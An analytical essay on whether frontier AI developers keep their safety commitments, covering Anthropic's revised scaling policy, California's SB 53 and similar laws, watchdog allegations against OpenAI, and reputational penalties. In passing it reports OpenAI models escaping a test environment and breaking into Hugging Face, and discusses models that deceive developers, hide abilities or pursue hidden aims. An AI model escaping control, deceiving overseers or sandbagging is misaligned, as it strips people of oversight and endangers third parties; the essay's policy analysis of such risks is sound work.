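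In Google's case, the dispute was about which model the company had released. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had confirmed through further safety evaluations that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new model and that the spokesperson's first answer was wrong.

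OpenAI defended a release that same month by saying its own framework was ambiguous about when certain safeguards applied. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. As Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle such a dispute before the model ships, so the company's reading stands.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks, and for more than two years it included a conditional promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original statement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures could not keep up.

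Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more exact. It described the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. If a model needed these protections and did not yet have them, Anthropic would not train another model that was equally or more capable. If a model in training turned out to be that capable, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

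Anthropic qualified this promise in a footnote, saying it might lower its requirements if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Its board could also change any part of the policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry needs, and says of those measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

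| If Anthropic's safeguards are not ready and... | 2025 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| no competitor is close | Pause | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| at least one close competitor is careless | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the footnote | No promise to delay |

The situation with a careless competitor matters most, because Anthropic thinks it is likely to arise. Previously, the company could escape its promise in that situation only by publicly lowering its own standard, which it no longer has to do. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

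Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. This made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act, and American politics had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers. It said it could have defined its future standards so loosely that it would easily meet them, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

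Another reason concerns honesty. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But he has identified a real problem with strict promises, which is that the more a bad test result would hurt the company, the stronger its incentive not to look for one. Dropping the promise relieves the pressure, but letting outsiders run the tests would also relieve it.

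The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic as "basically giving up on hard commitments" and adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Two changes are evidence for this. After Anthropic ran its tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied the ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who could get access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic explained the first change by saying that rushing made the tests worse, and the second by saying that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

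The timing of version 3.0 also invites suspicion, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would probably not have forced a pause, though. The old policy required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument about the risk from misaligned models. The company had just published a report on much the same subject.

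On balance, Anthropic seems to have made the change in good faith. It did so publicly, explained why, and acted before the old promise forced it to stop. Its earlier conduct is harder to defend. Employees had repeatedly told at least one outside critic that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it, and Karnofsky has accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. People may therefore have joined or supported the company on a false understanding, even if nobody lied to them.

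The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the ninth in under three years. Some recent changes make the policy stricter. For example, the company must now disclose when it redacts a public risk report, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, can request external review. Other changes loosen it. Anthropic used to promise the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises them to at least 200 employees. The company also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy doesn't cover, a promise that is almost impossible to break. According to Anthropic (2026), this version was still in force in early December.

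### Why a sincere company may go ahead

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. If a careful company stops, its rivals keep going, and it loses customers, investors and eventually the ability to train leading models. It can then no longer do safety research on those models, and governments and other companies have less reason to listen to it. The least careful developers determine how fast the field moves. A company that sincerely wants to reduce the danger might therefore release a model it cannot show is safe.

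A hypothetical example shows how much a careful developer would have to influence its rival for this argument to hold. Suppose a careless developer has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful one has a 2% chance, and the two risks are independent. If the careful developer drops out, the total risk is 5%. If it stays and has no effect on its rival, the total is about 6.9%. To bring the total back to 5%, its research, example and lobbying would have to cut the rival's risk to about 3.1%, a reduction of nearly two-fifths. It might manage that, but its presence could also make the rival hurry. The company also makes this estimate itself, while its revenue depends on the answer.

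In January 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who prefers risk reports to safety cases, estimated how likely companies are to succeed in making high-assurance safety cases. These are thorough, auditable arguments that a company is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, and one possible standard is a risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He put the chance of success at under 20% if, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work.

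He had two main technical reasons. A company would need to protect its models from the best state hackers, which he thought none could do in time without crippling its productivity. It would also have to rule out that a model was secretly pursuing its own aims. Even if, with luck, all the evidence looked favourable, he might still put the chance of such hidden aims at 3%, and the company would need a further argument to reduce that to about a twelfth.

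Greenblatt did not expect companies to wait until they could make such a case, because that could take many years. He thought they would probably carry on even if they believed they were imposing a 5% chance of existential catastrophe every year, though some might stop if they put the risk above 50%. More controversially, he argued that a company notably more responsible than its rivals often should not pause, because it could use its powerful models to reduce the danger from theirs. He said he would think worse of Anthropic's judgement if it intended to pause in this way.

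Greenblatt's argument depends on the company really being more responsible, and he expected the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way about themselves. If every developer believes it is the careful one, none of them stops. Outsiders can't easily tell a company that goes ahead for his reasons from one that does so for money and cites his reasons.

The forecast remains open until early 2029, when his four years end. Anthropic's decision a year later to drop its unilateral promise fits his expectations, but its conduct in November 2026 is more mixed evidence. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. Its policy does not appear to have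 required either step.

The delay shows that a leading company can slow down a little by itself, and Anthropic's share price even rose on the news. But Greenblatt had predicted that companies would delay only briefly for safety, and six weeks is brief compared with the years he had in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the industry to slow down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

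### What still holds companies to their promises

Promises can still influence a company that faces no penalty for breaking them. Employees are probably the strongest influence, because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily leave. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but the mechanism is plausible. It can also work against Anthropic. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before its November delay.

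Greenblatt suggested that a company could use this influence to bind itself by explaining exactly when it would pause, publicly or just to its staff, and asking employees to hold it to that. No company had done so by January 2025, which he took as some evidence that none would make a very costly pause. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But employees can only report breaches of the policy's current text, and many of the people best placed to object own shares that a launch may make more valuable.

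Safety work can also continue out of habit, because the staff, tools and launch steps that a company adds to keep a promise tend to remain after the original reason has gone. Anthropic says its old policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and in version 3.0 it promised to maintain or improve them. Softer goals can work too. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set out to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. By its own assessment, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

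A public promise may also create legal liability. If a company knowingly acts against its public statements, customers or investors who relied on them may be able to sue for deception. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, so many more investors could now try. But the same risk gives lawyers a reason to make promises vaguer. A company is also much safer legally if it openly changes its policy before acting differently than if it quietly breaks it.

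The chemical industry has tried voluntary promises with little enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in the industry collapsed. The main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, whose members pledged to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety. The programme had no explicit sanctions for members who ignored the codes.

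In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of the programme's members with those of other chemical companies over several years. They found no evidence that membership made companies improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. One explanation is that companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

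Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the study could not fully adjust for. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk of an AI catastrophe. Still, the study is better evidence about the effect of promises than the White House study, because it follows companies with and without the promise over time. King and Lenox could make this comparison only because American law required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not their owners had joined. No comparable record exists for AI, so nobody can yet run the same test on the companies that signed at Seoul.

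## Laws that hold companies to their own rules

California was the first American state to make frontier AI developers keep their own safety promises. Under SB 53, a large developer has to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Legislators left most of the content to the developer, so a company like xAI can still choose a lax limit on how often its models give dishonest answers. But the state can sue if the company releases a model that exceeds that limit. New York and Illinois have copied this design, and the EU's Code of Practice contains a stricter version.

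### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires only large frontier developers to write and follow a framework. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It is large if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a very powerful model and little revenue could therefore release it without a framework, though it would still have to publish a basic report on the model and could not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

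The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If human hackers direct the model throughout an attack, the attack probably doesn't count, so a developer that hides how much its model helps such hackers may not break this law.

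A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments required by the framework, their results, and how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

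Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, even if it is only property damage. So does a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. If an AI agent breaks into another company's network without deceiving its developer, hurting anyone or doing enormous damage, the developer probably does not have to report it.

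A large developer can violate SB 53 by failing to publish or report what the law requires, by failing to comply with its own framework, or by making a false or misleading statement. Good faith is a defence only for false or misleading statements. A company that releases a model in breach of its own framework therefore violates the law even if it honestly misunderstood the framework.

### Good faith as a legal defence

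SB 53 forbids developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exception and a cut in the maximum penalty among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

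Only the state's attorney general can sue. The case is civil, so the state would usually have to prove its claims only to the standard of more likely true than not. It would have to prove that the statement was false or misleading and that the error was important. A developer must meet both conditions of the exception, so the state can then win by showing either that the company did not believe what it wrote or that no reasonable developer would have written it. The statute does not specify who has to prove these points, but courts often put the burden on whoever relies on an exception, which would help the state.

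Suppose a developer reports that its tests found no sign that its model could carry out a major cyberattack by itself, but the model had shown dangerous skill in four of the five versions of the test it ran. To disprove good faith, the attorney general would need evidence of what people at the company knew, such as a message telling the report's author to leave out those four results.

Even if the testers sincerely thought those four versions were faulty, the state could argue that they acted unreasonably because they never checked the fifth version for the same fault. SB 53 can therefore punish sincere self-deception, whereas prosecutors who charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud had to allege deliberate deceit. The reasonableness condition gives some legal force to the duty to search, one of the four duties of good faith.

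A requirement to act reasonably may not have much force yet. A developer accused of discarding test runs could call experts to testify that other companies do the same, and the state would struggle to point to an accepted standard that forbids it. Many careless practices may pass as reasonable until the field agrees on better ones.

It is also unclear whose good faith counts. If a manager conceals a bad result from the colleague who writes the report, the colleague writes it in good faith. A court might attribute the manager's knowledge to the company. Even if it did not, the state could argue that the company acted unreasonably by using a reporting process that let one manager suppress a dangerous result.

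The first version of New York's RAISE Act used a different test. According to the National Law Review, it banned knowingly false or materially misleading statements and omissions. A careless company could have avoided liability by showing that it didn't know its statement was false. But a company that knowingly left out four bad results would have been easier to hold liable, because the ban explicitly covered omissions. California's law covers an omission only if it makes the company's statements misleading or if the missing material belonged in a document the law requires.

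### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, contains California's good-faith exception almost word for word. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley, and signed the amended version in March 2026. Unlike California, New York gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules under the act and to consider further reporting requirements. If developers respond to the law with vague frameworks, the office might be able to demand more detail without new legislation.

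The Illinois General Assembly also copied the exception. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 and it takes effect in January 2027. The duty to write and follow a framework starts a year later, as do the yearly audits. Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make companies easier to compare.

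| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code (signatories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow own framework starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Required quality of framework | Describes approach to ten topics | Describes the same topics "in detail" | Same as California | "State-of-the-art" |
| After a material change | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days |
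| Allowance for good faith | Excuses statements that were also reasonable | Same | Same | Leniency for signatories still implementing the Code |

Of these laws, only California's and the EU's already bind developers to their frameworks. The July 2025 *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the EU timetable. The legal duties behind the Code began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

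In the EU, a company's framework must be sound as well as public. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to justify their risk tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. At least once a year, signatories must also assess whether they followed their framework, record any failures and the reasons for them, and plan how to prevent more. A company that had broken its own rules would have to record this or falsify the assessment.

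The AI Office has promised some leniency to signatories that fall short at first. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it acknowledges that they may need time to put all the measures in place, particularly for cybersecurity. It will "not necessarily" treat them as having broken their commitments, but will consider them to be acting in good faith and help them comply. The FAQ refers to the period immediately after signing but gives no end date for this treatment. A signatory with the same gaps several years later would have a much weaker claim to leniency.

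A Californian court would ask whether a company believed a particular past statement and had reason to. The AI Office starts by assuming that a company means well because it has signed the code of practice. Companies that do not sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the AI Act, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. This gives cautious companies a reason to sign, but an insincere company can sign too. A signatory can also withdraw at any time, although it would still have to obey the AI Act.

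### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the older of its two safety frameworks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks.

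A High rating triggers several safeguards, including one meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities while staff use it heavily for research. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had questioned Google about Deep Think, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without this safeguard.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI said the safeguard was necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. OpenAI admitted that its framework was ambiguous on this point and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to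 measure long-range autonomy.

OpenAI seems to have handled uncertainty inconsistently. It assumed the worst about the model's hacking skill because it could not rule the worst out, but it accepted indirect evidence that the model lacked autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Still, OpenAI may have believed its own reading, and an outsider cannot tell from the published documents whether it did.

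That belief would be only a partial defence. If a court decided that the framework required the safeguard, OpenAI's sincerity would not excuse the release. It could excuse OpenAI's public statement that it had complied, if the statement was also reasonable. Under SB 53, courts are to interpret the act liberally, in line with its purposes, but the act contains no rule for interpreting a company's ambiguous framework.

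In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, reportedly working independently for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argues that a model that could do this clearly has long-range autonomy (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). He is probably right about those models, but they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the break-in is weak evidence about what OpenAI could reasonably have believed in February.

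The break-in also led several experts to think OpenAI's models had reached "Critical", the top level in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. When asked whether the models were Critical, the company did not answer directly and said it was conducting a review. Johnston thought they were Critical on a plain reading of the definition, but he conceded that the definition was open to dispute. It refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws the models had exploited were severe enough.

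By then, OpenAI had named a different document as its framework under SB 53. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, sorts models into three risk tiers and describes the top cyber tier in nearly the same words as Critical, but it does not repeat the promise to halt development. OpenAI describes this document as meeting "baseline legal requirements" and reserves the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go further. The state would therefore probably struggle to enforce the halt as part of OpenAI's binding framework. It might still have a case if OpenAI misled the public about the promise, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

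### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second set of allegations, in September 2026, concerned this newer framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project considers each release a violation. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

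The allegation is stronger for some risks than for others:

| Risk | What the binding framework contains | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | Ratings under the Preparedness Framework, including "Critical" for Astra |
| Harmful manipulation | No defined tiers, because the approach is "exploratory" | No tier |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly described as exploratory | No tier, and no equivalent category in the Preparedness Framework, according to the Midas Project |

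Readers can infer Astra's likely cyber tier because the two documents define the top level similarly. They have no equivalent rating to consult for loss of control, the risk that the July break-in had made most prominent.

OpenAI does not expressly promise in its framework to publish a tier for each model. It says that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" at launch. OpenAI could argue in its defence that those details need not include the tier.

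This does not fully answer the allegation, because SB 53 itself requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducts under its framework, along with their results. OpenAI also writes in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and likelihood of loss-of-control risks. It therefore had to publish a summary and the results of any such assessment it made for the three models, and if it made none, it appears not to have followed its framework.

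OpenAI's best reply would be that its published safety reports already contain such a summary under another name. If they don't, the September allegation looks stronger than the February one, which depended on how to read an ambiguous condition. Good faith would again be no defence to a failure to publish.

No authority is known to have ruled on either allegation. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, and no court has decided the case.

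### Vague promises and looser rules

Johnston called the alleged February violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 demands so little. He said the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when necessary, and requires only that the company follow the plan and be honest about it. Holding a company to a plan it chose gives it a reason to promise less.

Suppose one developer promises outside testers at least four weeks with every new model, then breaks its framework by giving them three because a launch date moves. Another developer promises only to consult outsiders where appropriate, and decides that it never is. The second developer has probably complied, although its model had less scrutiny. OpenAI's framework similarly says that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". This wording does not show that OpenAI avoids outside testing, but it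 would make it hard to sue the company for doing too little.

Companies can also loosen a clear rule. In all three American states, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. These provisions don't require the new rule to be as strict as the old one. A company might change a rule just before a launch and publish the change weeks later. It is unclear whether the company must follow the older published version in the meantime.

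The duty to justify changes still lets the state challenge a company that misstates its reasons. If a company says that it dropped a safeguard because new research showed it was useless, but internal emails show that the real reason was a launch date, the justification may itself be an illegal misleading statement. Under a purely voluntary policy, outsiders would rarely see those emails. But the ban on false statements doesn't stop a company from lowering a standard because competitors have lower ones, as long as it says so honestly.

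The EU limits vague and weakened promises more directly than California does. A signatory to the Code has to keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art", so a company that writes a weak framework could break the Code even if it follows that framework fully. The term is imprecise, and the state of the art may become harder to identify if the leading companies all lower their standards. Even so, an EU regulator can object to a framework because it is weak, whereas Californian officials mostly have to wait until a company breaks its framework or misleads people about it.

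### What lawmakers can learn from disclosure

Supporters of SB 53 defend its weak standards as a way to learn what stronger ones should contain. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that early rules may lock in bad policies, while late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. They propose "trust but verify", in which companies disclose the evidence behind their practices, public bodies check it, and lawmakers use it to write later policies. They think SB 53 should not be the final law on advanced AI.

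This defence is reasonable for a technology that changes so fast. Even without a ruling, the dispute over OpenAI's tiers has shown lawmakers that a developer can name several risk categories in a binding framework and then publish no result for one of them. A later law could easily require a result for every category.

Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the main definitions in the state's law every year and recommend changes, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly reports on safety incidents. Starting in 2028, New York's new office must recommend any changes it thinks the state's law needs.

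But officials may learn less than supporters hope. California's incident reports will be anonymised and aggregated, and there may be few incidents to report because the law defines critical incidents narrowly. Summaries of the risks from companies' internal use of their models are exempt from public records requests, so outside researchers cannot check the summaries against later events.

The disclosures may also be hard to compare, because SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and tests. One company may call a risk "low" that another would call "moderate". Researchers could test Responsible Care because emissions records measured the same thing at every company. To find out whether SB 53 makes companies safer, legislators will probably have to require every developer to report at least a few of the same measurements.

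## Loss of trust and reputational damage

Misleading people can hurt a company even if no court rules against it. Customers can leave, investors can offer less for its shares, and engineers can quit. A company's reputational penalty is the value it loses because others trust it less, not counting fines and damages. Two AI developers that sold shares to the public in 2026 warned investors about this risk. SpaceX, which owns xAI, warned that the imagery its chatbot Grok can create might trigger "reputational damage" or a "user or advertiser backlash", according to Gizmodo. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "reputational harm" if its models developed faster than its safety measures.

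### Who can impose the penalty

| Who | What they would have to learn | Whether they suffer themselves | What they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | That the company misled them about a model they use | Sometimes, if the fault affects their own data or work | Subscriptions and contracts |
| Investors | That the company hid a problem, and roughly what it will cost | Yes, if they paid too much for their shares | New money, or the price they will pay |
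| Employees | Little, since some of them saw the evidence | Sometimes, through their shares and professional reputation | Their labour and their silence |
| Business partners | That the company may also mislead or embarrass them | Often, if their products depend on the model | Computing power, distribution or technology |
| Regulators | How a submission differs from the company's own records | Yes, if the public blames them for a disaster | The benefit of the doubt |

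Most people whose trust a company could lose depend on someone else to tell them what went wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 harmful AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a rise in recorded incidents from 149 in 2023 to 362 in 2025, and considers these counts severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents. An incident shows only that a model did harm. To learn that a safety case was misleading, someone has to compare it with what the company knew, and few customers will ever read the safety case.

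Business partners are fewer and better informed, and can quickly do a lot of damage. In August 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular coding tool, after SpaceX bought Cursor's maker. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Is Cutting Cursor Off From Its Models* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. Roughly a million paying developers stood to lose direct access to OpenAI's models, with less than three months' notice. The dispute was not about safety, and distrust may not have been OpenAI's only motive, since SpaceX is a competitor.

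### What event studies have found

Economists usually estimate reputational penalties with event studies. They take the fall in a company's share price when news of misconduct breaks and subtract the part explained by the wider market. Suppose the share price of a company worth $100 billion falls by 6% on a day when those of similar companies fall by 1%. The unexplained 5% is worth $5 billion. If investors expect $3 billion in fines and damages, the remaining $2 billion is the estimated reputational penalty. This estimate can also include other things investors feared, such as the cost of fixing the product or the prospect of stricter laws.

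A company that lies about its finances can suffer a very large reputational penalty. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursued for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the reputational penalty was more than 7.5 times as large. For each dollar by which a company had falsely inflated its market value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08 when the truth came out. About $0.36 of the extra loss came from expected legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation, meaning lower sales and higher costs of borrowing and doing business.

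The findings for pollution were different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies' shares fell over the two days around the first press report of a violation, but by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, also titled *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. In more recent data, they found smaller falls in share prices and, again, no significant reputational penalty on average.

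The usual explanation is that customers and investors punish a company more for harming them than for harming strangers. Investors who discover false accounts have reason to doubt the company's next accounts too, so they demand a higher return or sell. By contrast, people living beside a polluted river may never have bought anything from the polluter, and its customers still get the same product at the same price.

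But misreporting usually involves deceit, whereas a chemical spill can be an accident, so markets might be punishing dishonesty regardless of whom it hurts. This matters for AI because a misleading safety case is dishonest but may endanger people with no ties to the company.

### Whom a misleading safety case harms

Suppose a developer hides tests showing that its AI agent sometimes deletes users' files. Its customers bear the damage, and many would leave if they found out. Now suppose it hides tests showing that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The product still works just as well for honest customers, and some may even prefer fewer safeguards. If the usual explanation is right, the reputational penalty will be weakest for the catastrophic risks that frontier safety cases mainly address.

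Customers could take a developer's lie about weapons as a warning that its product may also have faults that affect them directly. A bank that lets an AI agent move money relies on the developer's word about testing and monitoring, so it might reasonably drop a developer that told such a lie. Customers and investors would also suffer in a large enough catastrophe, but any one of them could do little to prevent it by leaving, and would give up a useful product or a profitable investment.

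Securities law has a similar gap. American companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. These include harm to other people only if it could cost the company money. Among the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched, the companies' filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of incidents that damaged public information, democracy or the distribution of power.

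Anthropic's IPO filing was unusually frank. It warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that it said little about the risks to anyone other than investors.

Disclosure to investors can still help workers and the public. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a study in which share prices fell less after an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. The smaller drop gives companies a reason to be candid, but a vague warning might protect them just as well. After the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of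 cyberattacks regardless of how exposed they were, and the warnings became worse predictors of breaches.

### Volkswagen and its rivals

Volkswagen cheated on safety-related tests, which deceived its customers but mostly harmed other people. It sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it recognised an official emissions test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Anyone who lived near a busy road breathed the fumes, not only the buyers who had paid for "clean diesel".

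Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on real roads with portable instruments, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

Volkswagen's shares fell by about a third in two trading days after the news became public, a loss of roughly €25 billion. Its fines, settlements, repairs and buy-backs eventually cost more than €30 billion. Subtracting these costs from the fall in share value would leave no reputational penalty, although investors in 2015 could not have known the final bill. The group sold more cars worldwide in 2016 than in 2015 and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker, helped by strong sales in China.

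Other German carmakers lost business too. *Firms and Collective Reputation*, by Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues, estimates that the scandal cost BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart about 105,000 sales in the United States, worth $5.2 billion. Some buyers were avoiding all diesels, but the paper attributes most of the loss to damaged trust in German carmakers. This distrust had some basis, since Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, later paid to settle American claims that it had also cheated on emissions.

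A safety incident at one AI developer can damage trust in the others. Ortutay reports that Anthropic warned investors about a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI, even one that its own models did not cause. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, many other companies had to defend their own products. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signers of a letter urging the US government not to ban models that anyone can download. OpenAI signed the letter later.

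When a company's dishonesty also damages its rivals' reputations, the company bears only part of the harm it causes. An honest company also benefits less from its honesty, because customers may distrust the whole industry. But every developer has a reason to want better conduct from the others, which may make some more willing to accept common rules.

### AI companies after safety failures

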